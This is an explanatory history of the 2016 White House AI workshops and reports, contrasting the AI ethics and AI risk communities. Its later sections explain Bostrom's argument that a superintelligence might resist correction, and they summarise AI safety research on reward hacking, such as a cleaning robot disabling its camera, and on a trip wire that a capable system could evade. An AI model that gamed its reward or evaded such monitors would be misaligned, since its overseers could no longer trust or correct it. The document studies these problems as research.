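# The 2016 Obama White House workshops and reports on artificial intelligence, and how they handled AI ethics and AI risk

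## The two communities and the White House before May 2016

Between May and December 2016, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the US president on science, co-hosted a series of public events on artificial intelligence, asked for public comments and worked on a set of reports. The main report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (the "October report"), came out on 12 October 2016 and contained 23 recommendations. Barack Obama then had a little over three months left in office.

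Two groups wanted the government to address different harms that AI might cause. The AI ethics community consisted of researchers and advocates concerned with systems already in use. They asked whether these systems discriminate, who is responsible for automated decisions, how the systems affect workers, and how much power they give the companies that run them. The AI risk community consisted of researchers and organisations concerned with future, far more capable systems and the chance that people would lose control of them. These labels are used for convenience, and many computer scientists fit neither. By the time of the 2016 events, the ethics community had dealt with the White House for two years. The risk community had a best-selling book, famous backers and new funding, but hardly any documented dealings with Washington.

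### What the White House offices could do

Congress established OSTP in 1976. Its staff advise the president on policy and budgets involving science and technology, and build partnerships with industry, universities and other levels of government. The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) coordinates science policy and research spending across executive branch departments. OSTP's director, who in 2016 was the physicist John Holdren, manages the council. The NSTC works through committees of officials, and one of its subcommittees wrote the October report.

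The National Economic Council, which had a seat on that subcommittee, does similar work for economic policy. President Clinton (1993), in *Executive Order 12835*, directed it to coordinate economic policy-making and the advice that reaches the president, check that decisions fit the president's goals, and monitor how departments carry them out.

None of the three can write a binding rule for a company, fine it or license its products. Other agencies hold those powers, such as the Department of Transportation for cars and drones and the Federal Trade Commission for consumer protection. OSTP can bring people together, raise questions with officials who have those powers, and influence what kinds of research the government funds. An outside group that persuaded OSTP got a hearing and perhaps a line in a report, but it still had to argue for regulation elsewhere.

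### The AI ethics community and the Big Data reports

Before 2016, much of the discussion now labeled "AI ethics" was labeled "big data". The two subjects also overlapped technically, because AI researchers had developed many of the methods that came to be called big data, as the National Science and Technology Council observed. *Civil Rights, Big Data, and Our Algorithmic Future*, by Rieke, Robinson and Yu, presented the advocates' view that computers were making more and more of the decisions about jobs, housing, health care and criminal justice, so arguing about civil rights increasingly meant arguing about how a computer system works.

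A dispute about surveillance gave the community a way into the White House. On 17 January 2014, in a speech on reforming how US intelligence agencies intercept communications, Obama asked his counselor John Podesta to spend 90 days studying how big data was affecting the economy, government and society. The review was expected to focus on privacy, but according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS, discrimination also emerged as a concern in meetings where civil rights leaders described employers who mapped where applicants lived and rated them accordingly. During the review, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 200 national organisations, and 13 other groups published civil rights principles for big data.

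OSTP also took the review to universities, with public events at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in New York and at Berkeley. The New York event, on 17 March 2014, is the most relevant here. OSTP co-hosted it with New York University and the Data & Society Research Institute, which studies the social effects of data technology, according to *More Big (Data) Ideas*, a post on the White House site by Nicole Wong, the deputy US chief technology officer. Data & Society's *The Social, Cultural & Ethical Dimensions of "Big Data"* (2014) says danah boyd organised the event with help from Helen Nissenbaum, Geoffrey Bowker and Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft and MIT who would co-chair the first AI Now symposium in July 2016. One workshop was on algorithmic accountability, including whether markets or regulation could hold such systems to account and what part journalists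 should play. Another was on what happens to due process once predictive models are used in hiring, health care and policing. There was also a session on the civil rights principles.

Podesta's group delivered its report, the Executive Office of the President's *Big Data* (2014), on 1 May 2014. Holdren and Jeffrey Zients, director of the National Economic Council, both signed it. The group concluded that big data could cause harms beyond the loss of privacy, including intended or unintended discrimination.

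The argument rests on proxies. American banks used to draw lines around neighbourhoods where they would not lend, a practice known as redlining. Because neighbourhood is closely tied to race in the United States, a rule about addresses worked as a rule about race. The group feared that algorithms could "digitally redline" customers, tenants or job applicants in the same way while appearing neutral. Companies were already selling scores that rated people's finances, job security and suitability as tenants. The law regulates traditional credit scores and lets people correct the data behind them, but it did not cover many of the newer scores, and the people they rated had little means of finding mistakes.

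Two examples of unintended discrimination in the report are rather modest. Street Bump was a Boston phone app that used the phone's motion sensor to detect potholes and reported them to the city. Poor and elderly residents were less likely to own a smartphone, so the app could have steered repairs towards richer districts. The developers noticed in time and gave it first to the city's road inspectors, who cover every district equally. The other example was E-Verify, a federal database that employers use to check whether a new employee may legally work. A 2009 evaluation found that the system at first wrongly failed to confirm 0.3 percent of US citizens and 2.1 percent of non-citizens. The group reported as progress that initial mismatches later fell over five years, by 60 percent for citizens and 30 percent for non-citizens. Both rates fell, but on those figures the disadvantage of non-citizens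 relative to citizens grew, which the group did not mention.

As a remedy, the Executive Office of the President recommended that the Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission develop the technical skill to recognise discriminatory outcomes, and plan how to investigate and resolve violations of the law. Chris Calabrese of the American Civil Liberties Union told techPresident that it was huge for the report to acknowledge the problem at all. In a February 2015 interim report, the White House acknowledged the part that the civil rights principles had played in the review. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights noted this with some satisfaction in *In Interim Report, White House Emphasizes Civil Rights Implications of Big Data* (2015).

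The appendix to the 2014 report lists the organisations that the group met, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, ColorOfChange and the Leadership Conference, as well as Google, Facebook and data brokers such as Acxiom. OSTP's call for written comments drew 76 responses. No organisation from the AI risk community is on the list of meetings or the list of respondents. Their absence is hardly surprising for a review of consumer data and privacy, and is little evidence of OSTP's preferences. But when OSTP used much the same procedure for AI in 2016, one of the two communities had already been through a round of White House meetings, university events and public comment.

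The ethics community also had some federal research funding. A National Science Foundation award (abstract reproduced on Grantome) paid for a council of scholars from several disciplines to work on security, privacy, equality and access in big data research. *Perspectives on Big Data, Ethics, and Society*, by Metcalf, Keller and boyd, reports on the council's two years of meetings.

On 4 May 2016, one day after OSTP announced its AI workshops, the White House published another report in the series, *Big Data: A Report on Algorithmic Systems, Opportunity, and Civil Rights*. Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, DJ Patil, the chief data scientist, and Cecilia Muñoz, director of the Domestic Policy Council, wrote it, according to the mathbabe blog post *White House report on big data and civil rights* (2016). Smith and Holdren later signed the October report's covering letter. The May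 report covers credit, employment, higher education and criminal justice. Later that month, the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of risk scores in criminal justice.

They traced discrimination to the data and to the design of the algorithm, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *White House Releases Report on Big Data and Discrimination* summarises. If records are incomplete, outdated or unrepresentative, the system repeats their errors. The algorithm's design may also narrow a person's options for reasons outsiders cannot see.

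The trade site Nextgov, in *White House* (2016), retold two of the examples. People without a credit history cannot easily borrow, and a lender could help by scoring their phone bills, education or social connections instead. But if an applicant's friends also lack access to ordinary lending, a score that includes social connections will count that against the applicant. In the hiring example, an employer may build into a system the information that staff who live near the office tend to stay longer. The system then marks down people who live farther away, and this puts whole racial or income groups at a disadvantage. The officials proposed a principle they called "equal opportunity by design", which would make fairness a requirement from the start of a system's development.

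Little in the report was enforceable. White House officials said in their announcement, quoted in Schneier on Security's *White House Report on Big Data Discrimination* (2016), that they meant to identify problems and prompt discussion, not to offer remedies. They did recommend more research, stronger accountability, and standards for government and business. Lawyers at Fisher Phillips, in *Big Data, Background Checks, and Discrimination* (2016), found the report too vague to show what enforcement to expect or which institution would have to fix the problem. Wade Henderson, president of The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, welcomed the report in the group's *Civil and Human Rights Coalition Applauds Big Data and Civil Rights Report* (2016) and urged federal agencies to do more.

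### The AI risk community

The Next Web (2016) introduced the May report by comparing it with science fiction. It said that everyone knew about the robot takeover, but that badly designed algorithms were the more immediate concern. The AI risk community did take something like a takeover seriously, for reasons that had little to do with films and that depend on three terms.

The National Science and Technology Council uses the term "narrow AI" for systems that each handle one kind of task, such as translation, image recognition or a strategic game. The methods differ from task to task, and as of 2016 nobody had extended one of these systems into a broadly capable one. General AI, or artificial general intelligence, means a future system that performs at least as well as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means machine intelligence that far exceeds human ability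 in nearly every domain.

A feedback loop might lead from General AI to superintelligence. Designing AI systems is a cognitive task, so a sufficiently capable system could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Writers on the subject call this an "intelligence explosion". If it happened quickly, people would have little time to notice and correct a mistake.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, set out the danger in *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014). He argued that a machine could be dangerous without being malicious. A system could in principle pursue almost any goal with great skill, and for most goals it helps to acquire resources and stay switched on. A superintelligence whose makers had specified its goal slightly wrongly might therefore resist correction, so they would need a reliable way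 to control it before they built it. The book was dense but became a best-seller, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). In late 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking also told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, compared developing it to summoning a demon.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit whose founders included the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, brought together the people concerned with these questions and many of the people building AI at a conference in Puerto Rico. According to the institute's *AI conference* (2015), the meeting excluded the media and barred participants from sharing anyone's remarks without permission. *The Future of AI* (2015), also from the institute, lists Bostrom, Musk, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the three founders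 of the AI company DeepMind among the guests. Economists and lawyers came too.

An open letter followed. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice dated 11 January from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, counts over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the first signatories. Thousands more signed later. The text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is much milder than Bostrom's book. The signatories wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" and recommended research to ensure this. They did not mention superintelligence or extinction, and they asked nothing of any government. That restraint probably helps explain why the signatories ranged from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had worked on the dangers of superintelligence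 for years, to Yann LeCun, who headed Facebook's AI laboratory. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, reported that Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million on 15 January for research grants along the lines of the letter.

The community had scientific respectability and its own budget, but its documented links to the US government were thin. The links in the Future of Life Institute's guest list were through people who had left government. Charina Choi had worked at OSTP on advanced materials and open education before moving to Google. David Vladeck, a law professor, had directed consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. He had also moderated a panel at OSTP's Berkeley event on big data in April 2014, and is one of the few people documented as taking part in both communities' discussions.

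The community's best-documented contact with governments before 2016 took place at the United Nations. On 7 October 2015, Georgia's UN mission and the UN Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI) held a side event in New York on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (UNICRI, *CBRN National Action Plans*, 2015). Bostrom and Tegmark briefed the delegates on AI, including, according to Gizmodo Australia, the threat from superintelligence. It was Tegmark's first visit to the UN, and he called it quite an adventure in *AI safety at the United Nations* (2015).

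## The launch of the initiative and the events in Seattle, Washington and Stanford

Ed Felten, a computer scientist and deputy US chief technology officer at OSTP, announced the initiative in a White House blog post on 3 May 2016. Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016) reprinted most of the post. Felten justified the initiative by saying that AI, after a long period of slow progress, had produced a series of breakthroughs and attracted investment. AI systems still handled only narrow tasks, he wrote, but they were starting to matter in medicine, teaching, cars and drones.

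Felten described the risks in one short paragraph. He wrote that AI would create some jobs and phase out others. It could also "behave in surprising ways", while people increasingly relied on it to advise on decisions and run machinery. That description covers both scores that advise judges and self-driving cars. His list of risks included jobs, safety and regulation, and he added privacy and security as matters for government. He did not list superintelligence, nor did he list discrimination, although the White House published its civil rights report on big data the next day.

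Journalists raised the more dramatic possibilities themselves. In *White House Wants to Discuss the Pros and Cons of Artificial Intelligence*, Darrow (2016) wrote in Fortune that AI was either a huge benefit or an invitation to a technological takeover, depending on who was speaking. FedScoop's *White House studying benefits and risks of AI* mentioned Elon Musk's warnings but gave more space to Arati Prabhakar, director of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. She had said a week earlier that the best image recognition systems beat most people on average but made mistakes that no human would make.

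### The new subcommittee

In the same post, Felten announced a Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence within the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC). It would first meet the following week and later write the October report. According to the NSTC, the subcommittee's members were to follow the state of the art in government, industry and other countries, watch for important technical milestones, coordinate and share knowledge about the government's own use of AI, and help set federal research priorities. Felten emphasized the government's own use most. He hoped that agencies would be running pilot projects in areas such as health, criminal justice and social welfare by the end of the administration.

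Felten chaired the subcommittee jointly with Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Terah Lyons, an OSTP policy adviser, was its executive secretary. Its members included twenty departments and agencies, from the Department of Labor to the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency, and seven offices of the president's staff. The Department of Justice was a member, but the Federal Trade Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission were not. The 2014 big data review had asked those three to learn to recognise discriminatory algorithms. They may have been absent only because they are independent regulators, but it meant that most of the agencies that could have acted on the ethics community's complaints were not members of the body that wrote the report.

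### Four workshops or five

Felten announced four workshops in May, and some participants later gave the same number. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) counts the Pittsburgh workshop and three others, and the AI Now Institute also gives four. The National Science and Technology Council listed five because it included a Stanford event that was not in Felten's announcement. Inside Privacy (2016) recorded the workshops' original titles, several of which had changed by October.

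| Date (2016) | City | Title in the October report | Title as announced in May | Co-hosts with OSTP | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Seattle | AI, Law, and Governance | Legal and Governance Implications of Artificial Intelligence | National Economic Council; University of Washington | Full room |
| 7 June | Washington, DC | AI for Social Good | Artificial Intelligence for Social Good | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence; Computing Community Consortium | About 300, and over 3,500 online |
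| 23 June | Palo Alto | Future of AI: Emerging Topics and Societal Benefit | Not announced in May | Stanford University | Over 300 |
| 28 June | Pittsburgh | AI Technology, Safety, and Control | Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence | Carnegie Mellon University | – |
| 7 July | New York | Social and Economic Impacts of AI | The Social and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in the Near-Term | National Economic Council; New York University | – |
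| All five | | | | | Over 2,000 in person |

The Washington, D.C., and Stanford workshops account for only about 600 of the 2,000 attendees. The Seattle workshop filled only a law school courtroom, so most of the remaining roughly 1,400 probably went to Pittsburgh or New York.

OSTP had given each concern its own city, host and audience. Lawyers discussed accountability at a law school, computer scientists presented useful applications to their professional societies, and safety was discussed at a university known for engineering. The National Science and Technology Council's summary reflects this division, listing justice and fairness as a common theme in Seattle, Washington and New York, and safety engineering as a common theme in Pittsburgh. The arrangement had a practical advantage, since hosts who knew a subject could find good speakers on it. But someone worried about biased bail decisions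 could attend the relevant events without meeting anyone who worried about losing control of advanced systems. No event was assigned to weigh the two concerns against each other, so that job fell to the officials who drafted the report.

The universities and associations also organised separate meetings or conference sessions alongside all five public events, where government staff heard things that the public did not. In New York, for instance, 100 experts spent a day in private meetings before the public evening event. The surviving videos and programmes are therefore an incomplete record of the advice OSTP received.

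### Seattle: law and governance

The first workshop was on the afternoon of 24 May. According to the University of Washington's *UW to host first of four White House public workshops* (2016), the programme had an overview of the technology and then two panels. One was about the use of AI to make decisions in business and government. The other covered practical questions, such as when a government could let robots deliver the mail and how safe a pilotless aircraft must be before it carries parcels. The speakers were mainly law professors, computer scientists and officials, and none came from the AI risk community. They included Ryan Calo, the University of Washington law professor who helped organise the event, Jack Balkin of Yale Law School, and Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research.

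In his opening remarks, Felten raised the subject of long-term risk himself but set it aside, saying that some people described AI as a long-term threat but many AI experts doubted it. *The Obama administration is seeking policy advice from several AI experts* (2016), a news story reposted on a blog, quotes him as saying that the certain problem was keeping the technology "safe, controllable, and predictable" as it became more complex. Calo had said something similar the day before in KNKX's *White House, University of Washington Co-Host Artificial Intelligence Workshop* (2016). He knew that some people feared AI would run amok or wish humans ill, but he saw no evidence of it.

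"We are nowhere near the point of broadly regulating AI," Felten said, according to MIT Technology Review's *What to Do When a Robot Is the Guilty Party* (2016). Calo told the magazine that the government had ways to influence AI besides regulation, such as coordination among its agencies and its power as a buyer. An agency can, for example, decline to buy software that nobody can explain.

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, made the fullest case for postponing long-term questions. Conn (2016), writing for the Future of Life Institute in *The White House Considers the Future of AI*, reported his argument that there was ample time to deal with General AI and that jobs and privacy deserved attention now. He said that machine learning worked well only on tidy problems such as board games and highway driving, and that humans did 99 percent of the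 work in deep learning, the method behind the recent breakthroughs. He also argued that delay would do harm, because hospital errors were the third leading cause of death in the United States and better use of AI could prevent some of them.

Etzioni became less reassuring when an audience member questioned him, replying that software would behave unexpectedly more often as it grew more complex. In his talk, he also suggested having one AI system monitor another, because people might find it difficult to oversee a sophisticated program. He thereby conceded a good deal to the AI risk community, though his suggestion leaves open how anyone would establish that the monitoring system was reliable.

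Speakers on a panel about "artificial wisdom" discussed software that predicts who will commit further crimes and that appeared to be racially biased. This was almost certainly the software in ProPublica's investigation, published the day before. Balkin argued that the problem was "humans using technological tools to oppress other humans", not the AI itself. Several academics favoured giving companies that collect big data and use AI the status of "information fiduciaries". A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or a trustee, has a legal duty to act in good faith towards the people who depend on them. A developer with such a duty might be liable for training a system on poor data, or for building old prejudices about race, age or gender into it. The proposal goes further than Balkin's diagnosis, since it would cover developers who harmed people through carelessness rather than a wish to oppress them.

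Crawford was more concerned with the institutions that use these systems. She said that agencies that rely on AI for decisions need staff who understand the limits and biases of the data, and that programming students should also learn ethics. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, pointed out that learning systems often fail in ways that people do not, so their behavior outside the laboratory is hard to predict. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, wanted each maker of driverless cars to argue publicly that its vehicles were safe, choose measures of safety, and keep monitoring them as long as the vehicles were in use.

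### The comparison with an administrative agency

Before the workshop, Calo asked KNKX's listeners to imagine finding themselves on a no-fly list, where there might be no file to read, only a computer's estimate that they were likely to cause trouble. "How do you appeal that?" he asked. The most developed answer from the public events is a comparison that the National Science and Technology Council attributes to "one speaker", without naming the city. The council reports it among the arguments about fairness from the events in Seattle, Washington, D.C., and New York. The speaker may have been in Seattle, because the argument is a lawyer's and Seattle had the most lawyers on its programme, but this is a guess.

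The speaker compared an AI system to an administrative agency, such as the one that approves new medicines. Legislators delegate some of their authority to an agency because its staff know the subject better, but they attach conditions. The agency must follow due process, which generally means that people affected by a decision can learn the reasons and contest them. It must work openly enough for others to oversee it, and it may decide only the matters assigned to it. Some speakers wanted a similar theory for decisions delegated to machines. Applied to Calo's example, it would require the government to tell the passenger why the system had flagged them, let them challenge the result, and keep a score designed for airport security from being used in other decisions, such as hiring.

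The comparison usefully moves the argument away from whether an algorithm is clever or well meant. Courts require an agency to give reasons even when its experts are good. But an agency's staff can write down their reasons, while AI experts at the same workshops warned that advanced systems are inherently hard to explain because of their complexity and the amount of data they use. If that is right, a government that took the comparison seriously would have to keep some systems out of some decisions until researchers could explain them. The council recorded the comparison but did not draw this conclusion.

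### Washington: AI for social good

The second workshop, on 7 June at the Willard hotel, was much more cheerful. In *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good*, Helen Wright (2016) of the Computing Community Consortium, which promotes long-range computing research, wrote that attention to flashy robots had led people to overlook useful applications. The programme had panels on cities, the environment, health and public welfare (Computing Research Association, *Artificial Intelligence For Social Good*, 2016). Felten, Lyons and Jason Schultz of OSTP sat on the organising committee, so the White House helped choose the subjects.

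Speakers spent much of the day on working systems. Stephen Smith of Carnegie Mellon described traffic lights that adjust to approaching cars. In a Pittsburgh trial, they cut travel times by 25 percent and waiting times by over 40 percent, according to the organisers' account of the workshop, *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (Hager, Drobnis and colleagues, 2017). Henry Kautz of the University of Rochester used social media to track illness. One system finds Twitter posts sent from restaurants, checks whether the same people mention symptoms of food poisoning over the next 72 hours, and alerts health inspectors.

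Bias came up in the discussion of criminal justice. Two White House officials, Roy Austin of the Domestic Policy Council and Lynn Overmann of OSTP, described the difficulty of using unintentionally biased programs in work on crime and police brutality. Rayid Ghani of the University of Chicago also spoke. His centre had used risk scoring to predict which police officers were likely to have harmful encounters with the public. Hager and colleagues report that, compared with the existing warning system, the new one correctly identified 10 to 20 percent more of the officers who went on to have such incidents within a year and cut false alarms by 50 to 60 percent.

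Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, who worked on bird migration, explained the technical problem to Conn. Volunteer bird watchers go where they expect to find birds, and police patrol where they expect to find criminals, so both sets of records reflect where people looked as well as what was there. A system trained on arrest records may therefore send more patrols to districts that already have many, and the resulting arrests will seem to confirm its prediction. Dietterich said that researchers can model the bias and correct for it if the data vary enough, which in this case would mean that police had also patrolled other districts, but that nothing can be done when the bias is extreme. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research said that studying a system's errors becomes more serious "when data points are human".

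Hager and colleagues partly accepted these warnings. They wrote that an opaque algorithm might reach its conclusions through racist or sexist inferences, and that systems for social good must be open to inspection. They also suggested combining public records with "the growing body of surveillance data" to find people in danger of becoming homeless or going to prison, so that they could be helped early. But such a database, if used by an agency with other purposes, is close to what the civil rights groups had been warning about since 2014. The organisers acknowledged the problems of privacy and fairness and treated them mostly as research to be done alongside the work.

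General AI had no panel in Washington, and none of the talk titles refers to it. Hager and colleagues called concern about ethics, safety and the long-term future legitimate, but urged readers not to ignore the benefits. Conn tried to connect the day's subjects to her institute's concerns. She argued that omissions like the one in an early version of Smith's traffic system, which had left out pedestrians, are minor now but could become severe as AI grows more powerful. Kay Firth-Butterfield of the AI company Lucid, who had attended the Seattle workshop, told Conn that solving the transparency problem in today's systems would make future ones easier to understand.

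That is plausible for transparency. It works less well for the danger Bostrom had described, in which a system resists correction, because the traffic lights in Smith's example did not resist being changed to account for pedestrians.

### Stanford: the added event

The Stanford event took place on the evening of 23 June, during the Global Entrepreneurship Summit, a US government gathering that Obama addressed the next morning. Fifteen speakers from government and universities talked for four hours, according to Stanford Report's *At Stanford, experts explore artificial intelligence's social benefits* (2016). The hosts were Russ Altman, a professor of bioengineering and medicine, and Fei-Fei Li, who directed the university's AI laboratory.

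Altman and Li had given their views before the event in an interview, Stanford Report's *Stanford and White House host experts to discuss future social benefits* (2016). Altman wanted to make sure that advances in medicine did not benefit only a small part of society. Li said that self-driving cars would save lives but change the work of people who drive for a living, and that automated diagnosis raised questions of liability. She thought a single policy for AI made no more sense than one for electrical engineering. She said little about more distant dangers, except that neither the Terminator nor Baymax, the kindly robot in a Disney film, was about to move in next door. At the event, she said that whether AI would become a force of destruction depended partly on bringing more women into computer science.

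One co-host was the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford project that plans a series of reports over the coming century. Barbara Grosz of Harvard told the audience that the first report would look only as far as 2030 and deal with everyday uses of AI in cities, for example in poorer neighbourhoods, policing and transport. "We wanted to ground this study in real life," she said. The project published it in September 2016, and the National Science and Technology Council cited it in the October report. Five of the study's 17 authors (Calo, Etzioni, Gregory Hager, David Parkes and Milind Tambe) had spoken at the Seattle or Washington events, so the council was drawing partly on the same people when it cited both the study and what it had heard at the workshops.

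Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, asked in her speech how the government could include everyone in the conversation. She said that the White House would announce the following Monday a way for anyone to send in their views.

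## The Pittsburgh workshop on safety and control, June 2016

The Monday Smith had in mind was 27 June, when OSTP published its request for information. Felten was in Pittsburgh that day for two days of meetings about AI safety at Carnegie Mellon University, organised by William Scherlis, who directed the university's Institute for Software Research. *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control* (Spice, 2016) reported Scherlis's argument that engineers were still working out how to build AI systems, so they could make safety part of ordinary practice, ideally without giving up too much of what the systems could do or learn.

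On the event's web page, Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence*, the organisers wrote that many technical leaders saw confidence in safety as the main limit on the use of AI. They wanted AI researchers to work with the people who apply AI and with the "assurance community", engineers who specialise in establishing whether a system is safe enough to use. Their example was a driverless car in a highway construction zone on a rainy night, which may need to get a human driver's attention and hand over control. The problem is harder if the car's software keeps learning after its makers have tested it, or if it meets other systems that are also learning.

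### The speakers

The university's Science of Security Lablet, a computer security research group, co-sponsored an "exploratory technical workshop" on 27 June, while OSTP co-sponsored only the public workshop on 28 June. Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* lists 26 speakers over the two days. Scherlis and Felten also opened the second day.

| Session | Speakers |
|---|---|
| 27 June: Context | William Scherlis (Carnegie Mellon), Ed Felten (OSTP), Eric Horvitz (Microsoft) |
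| 27 June: Perspective | Andrew Moore (Carnegie Mellon), Richard Mallah (Future of Life Institute), Tom Mitchell (Carnegie Mellon) |
| 27 June: Focus | Dario Amodei (Google Brain), Claire Le Goues (Carnegie Mellon), Robert Rahmer (IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence) |
| 28 June: AI applications, safety requirements, big ideas | Manuela Veloso (Carnegie Mellon), John Launchbury (DARPA), Jason Matheny (IARPA), Andy Grotto (National Security Council) |
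| 28 June: AI algorithms, intrinsic safety, explanations, evaluations | Claire Tomlin (Berkeley), Tom Dietterich (Oregon State), Emma Brunskill (Carnegie Mellon), Michael Littman (Brown) |
| 28 June: Mathematical models and reasoning | Jeannette Wing (Microsoft), Kathleen Fisher (Tufts), Anupam Datta (Carnegie Mellon), Sarah Loos (Google) |
| 28 June: Systems and safety engineering | Mike Wagner (Carnegie Mellon), Drew Bagnell (Uber), Reid Simmons (National Science Foundation), Brian Murray (ZF, a maker of car parts), Doug Schmidt (Vanderbilt) |

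Mallah was the only speaker who worked for an organisation in the AI risk community. Amodei shared some of its concerns but worked on machine learning at Google. Staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) attended as audience members. Wing, Fisher and Loos represented verification, the study of how to prove that software behaves correctly, and Le Goues worked on software bugs. Veloso, Wagner, Bagnell, Simmons and Murray came from robotics or the car industry. Speakers often mentioned aircraft as a model, but none worked for an aircraft maker or an aviation regulator. Tomlin, a control engineer who had studied air traffic, had the closest background.

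In August, MIRI's newsletter pointed readers to four of the recorded talks, by Horvitz, Mallah, Amodei and Matheny. Only Matheny had spoken on the public day. The White House's safety workshop therefore had almost nobody from the AI risk community on its programme, and the talks that most interested that community took place the day before, under another sponsor. The audience was also small. One attendee estimated that 70 to 100 people were watching at any time, so most of the people missing from the attendance figures were probably in New York.

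### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Amodei spoke about *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper that he and five co-authors from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley had released five days earlier. The paper is about accidents, meaning cases where designers have one objective in mind but the system they build does something harmful that they did not expect. It illustrates these with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

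Many of their examples involve reinforcement learning, in which a program repeatedly observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the program to choose actions that bring more total reward. Programmers write the formula for the reward but not the actions, so they can fail in several ways. The formula may be wrong, it may take too many resources to apply often, or the program may learn from too little experience or the wrong kind.

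The problem of negative side effects comes from what the formula omits. Suppose the robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The formula doesn't include the vase, so the robot loses no reward by knocking it over, and training will favour that route if it is faster. Programmers can subtract points for broken vases, but they would have to do the same for damaged walls, shorted sockets and everything else in the building. A more general remedy is to penalise all change by subtracting d(sᵢ, s₀), a measure of the distance between the room's present state, sᵢ, and its starting state, s₀. But that gives the robot a reason to prevent every change, including changes that people make. Programmers could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is not always harmless, for instance when the robot is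 carrying something heavy.

Reward hacking occurs when a system earns its reward through an easy solution that defeats the reward's purpose. If a cleaning robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can get full marks by disabling its camera. The designer wanted a clean office but could only measure what the camera recorded, and intensive training on that measurement can raise the robot's score without making the office cleaner. Amodei and colleagues also gave a real case, in which researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would keep time. The algorithm produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. One of their proposed defences is a trip wire, a weakness that programmers deliberately leave in a system and monitor so that they can stop the system if it exploits it. Amodei and colleagues conceded that a sufficiently capable system might recognise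 the trip wire and avoid it while still doing harm elsewhere.

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a program whose work takes too long to judge fully each time. A person could best judge the robot's work by inspecting the office for hours, but nobody can do that after every training attempt. Programmers therefore train on signals that are easier to check, such as visible dirt, but these miss a good deal. The robot should throw away a stray candy wrapper but keep a stray phone, and it would be useless if it asked about every object. Amodei and colleagues suggested giving the program its true reward on only a small share of attempts and having it learn which of the easier signals predict that reward. They proposed testing this on simple control tasks, showing the program its reward on a random 10 percent of attempts, to see whether it still learned nearly as quickly.

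A program that learns by trial and error must sometimes try actions whose results it cannot predict. Some common methods choose an action at random now and then. In a video game this loses points, but the cleaning robot might put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. This is the problem of safe exploration. Engineers who train robot helicopters can add a fixed rule that makes the machine climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Such rules work when only a few things can go wrong and the engineers know all of them, which is unlikely for a system that runs a power grid. An alternative is to let the program experiment freely only where it can still recover, as a helicopter can when it flies high enough.

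Distributional shift means that the data a system receives in use differ from its training data. A robot that learned to clean factory floors may use chemicals that are too harsh for an office. The system may also be highly confident in its mistakes, so nobody knows to check them. In the paper's notation, the training data have probability distribution p₀ and the new data have distribution p\*. Statisticians can correct for the difference by weighting each training example x by p\*(x)/p₀(x), so that examples typical of the new setting count for more. This works only if the right answer y for a given input is the same in both settings, that is, if p₀(y|x) = p\*(y|x). That assumption might fail for the cleaning robot, since the same stain may call for different chemicals in a factory and an office. Nobody can check the assumption without correct answers from the new setting, and the correction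 becomes unreliable when the two settings differ greatly.

### Why sceptics accepted the paper

The paper's tone was deliberate. In Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion of AI safety "very hypothetical and speculative". He and his co-authors wrote that people could discuss accidents productively without extreme scenarios about superintelligence.

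This suited the workshops. Many speakers insisted that only short-term issues deserved discussion and then described problems of control, transparency and bias in their own work, as Conn (2016) observed in *Transcript*, the text of a podcast with Amodei and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Amodei said on the podcast that Oren Etzioni, who had argued in Seattle for leaving General AI until later, had praised the authors as the right people asking the right questions. Amodei thought such sceptics had objected mainly to vagueness, because they could not see how anyone would work on long-term risk. The paper addressed that objection by presenting problems that researchers could study through experiments. It also met a practical need at OSTP, which could influence research funding but could not regulate, because officials could support this research without taking a position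 on superintelligence.

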